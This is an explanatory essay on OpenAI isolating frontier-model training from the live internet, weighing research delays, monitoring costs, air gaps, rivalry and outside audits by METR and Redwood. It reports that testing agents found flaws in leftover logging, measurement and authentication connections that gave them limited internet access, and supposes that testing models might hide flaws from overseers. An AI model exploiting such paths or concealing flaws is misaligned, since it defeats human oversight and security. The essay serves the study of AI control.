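OpenAI says in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that live internet access isn't necessary for training or most evaluation. If that is right, a laboratory loses little usefulness by cutting access. The loss could still matter for the remaining evaluations, because saved pages go out of date and can't fully reproduce how a live service reacts. OpenAI will keep its models offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said how much better they must be.

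Isolation would disrupt the ministry more. Its procurement agent couldn't check whether a supplier had gone bankrupt that morning, so an official would have to. The personnel agent would barely be affected. This difference is a good reason for the ministry to isolate its agents office by office instead of applying one rule to all three.

Isolation also slows research. OpenAI said the August changes caused "great cost and delays". For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Staff then had to decide whether each workload could safely restart, and many needed changes first. They gave priority to safety and alignment research, which limits how much a long pause sets back work on the underlying problem.

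OpenAI's monitoring continuously uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it covers. The August and September pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. They stopped different work, so they can't be counted as 25 days of lost research, but the comparison suggests that permanent monitoring could eventually set research back more than occasional pauses.

An *air gap* is a stricter form of isolation that physically separates computers from outside networks. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said this would require research teams to work at data centers around the world, and that he doubted the added security would be worth it. His objection is strongest for a company whose researchers need constant access to machines in many places, and much weaker for a ministry with one small system for classified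 work.

A careful company may also fall behind less careful rivals. OpenAI says it accepted a competitive disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said it did so independently of any security incidents. The two companies made these decisions separately, and neither could count on the other to continue its slowdown.

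OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards to reduce this pressure. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a defined level of ability. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify the company's figures. Until someone can check compliance, a rival could claim to follow the standard while taking fewer precautions.

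Isolation can also give people false confidence. After July, OpenAI removed many of its research systems' connections but kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. Its testing agents found flaws in almost every one of these services, and the flaws gave the agents limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some of the remaining connections were needed for security, so an institution that lists only the connections its agents use for their work will overlook some of the most dangerous paths.

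A successful test may also reassure people too much. OpenAI used its own models to attack its defenses, and those models may share a blind spot with the agents they are testing or fail to report a flaw. Outside checks are therefore valuable, but they have been incomplete. After training resumed, METR and Redwood still hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs to the monitoring flaws they had found in an earlier review. OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other organizations access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can look for harmful behavior that never involves the internet.
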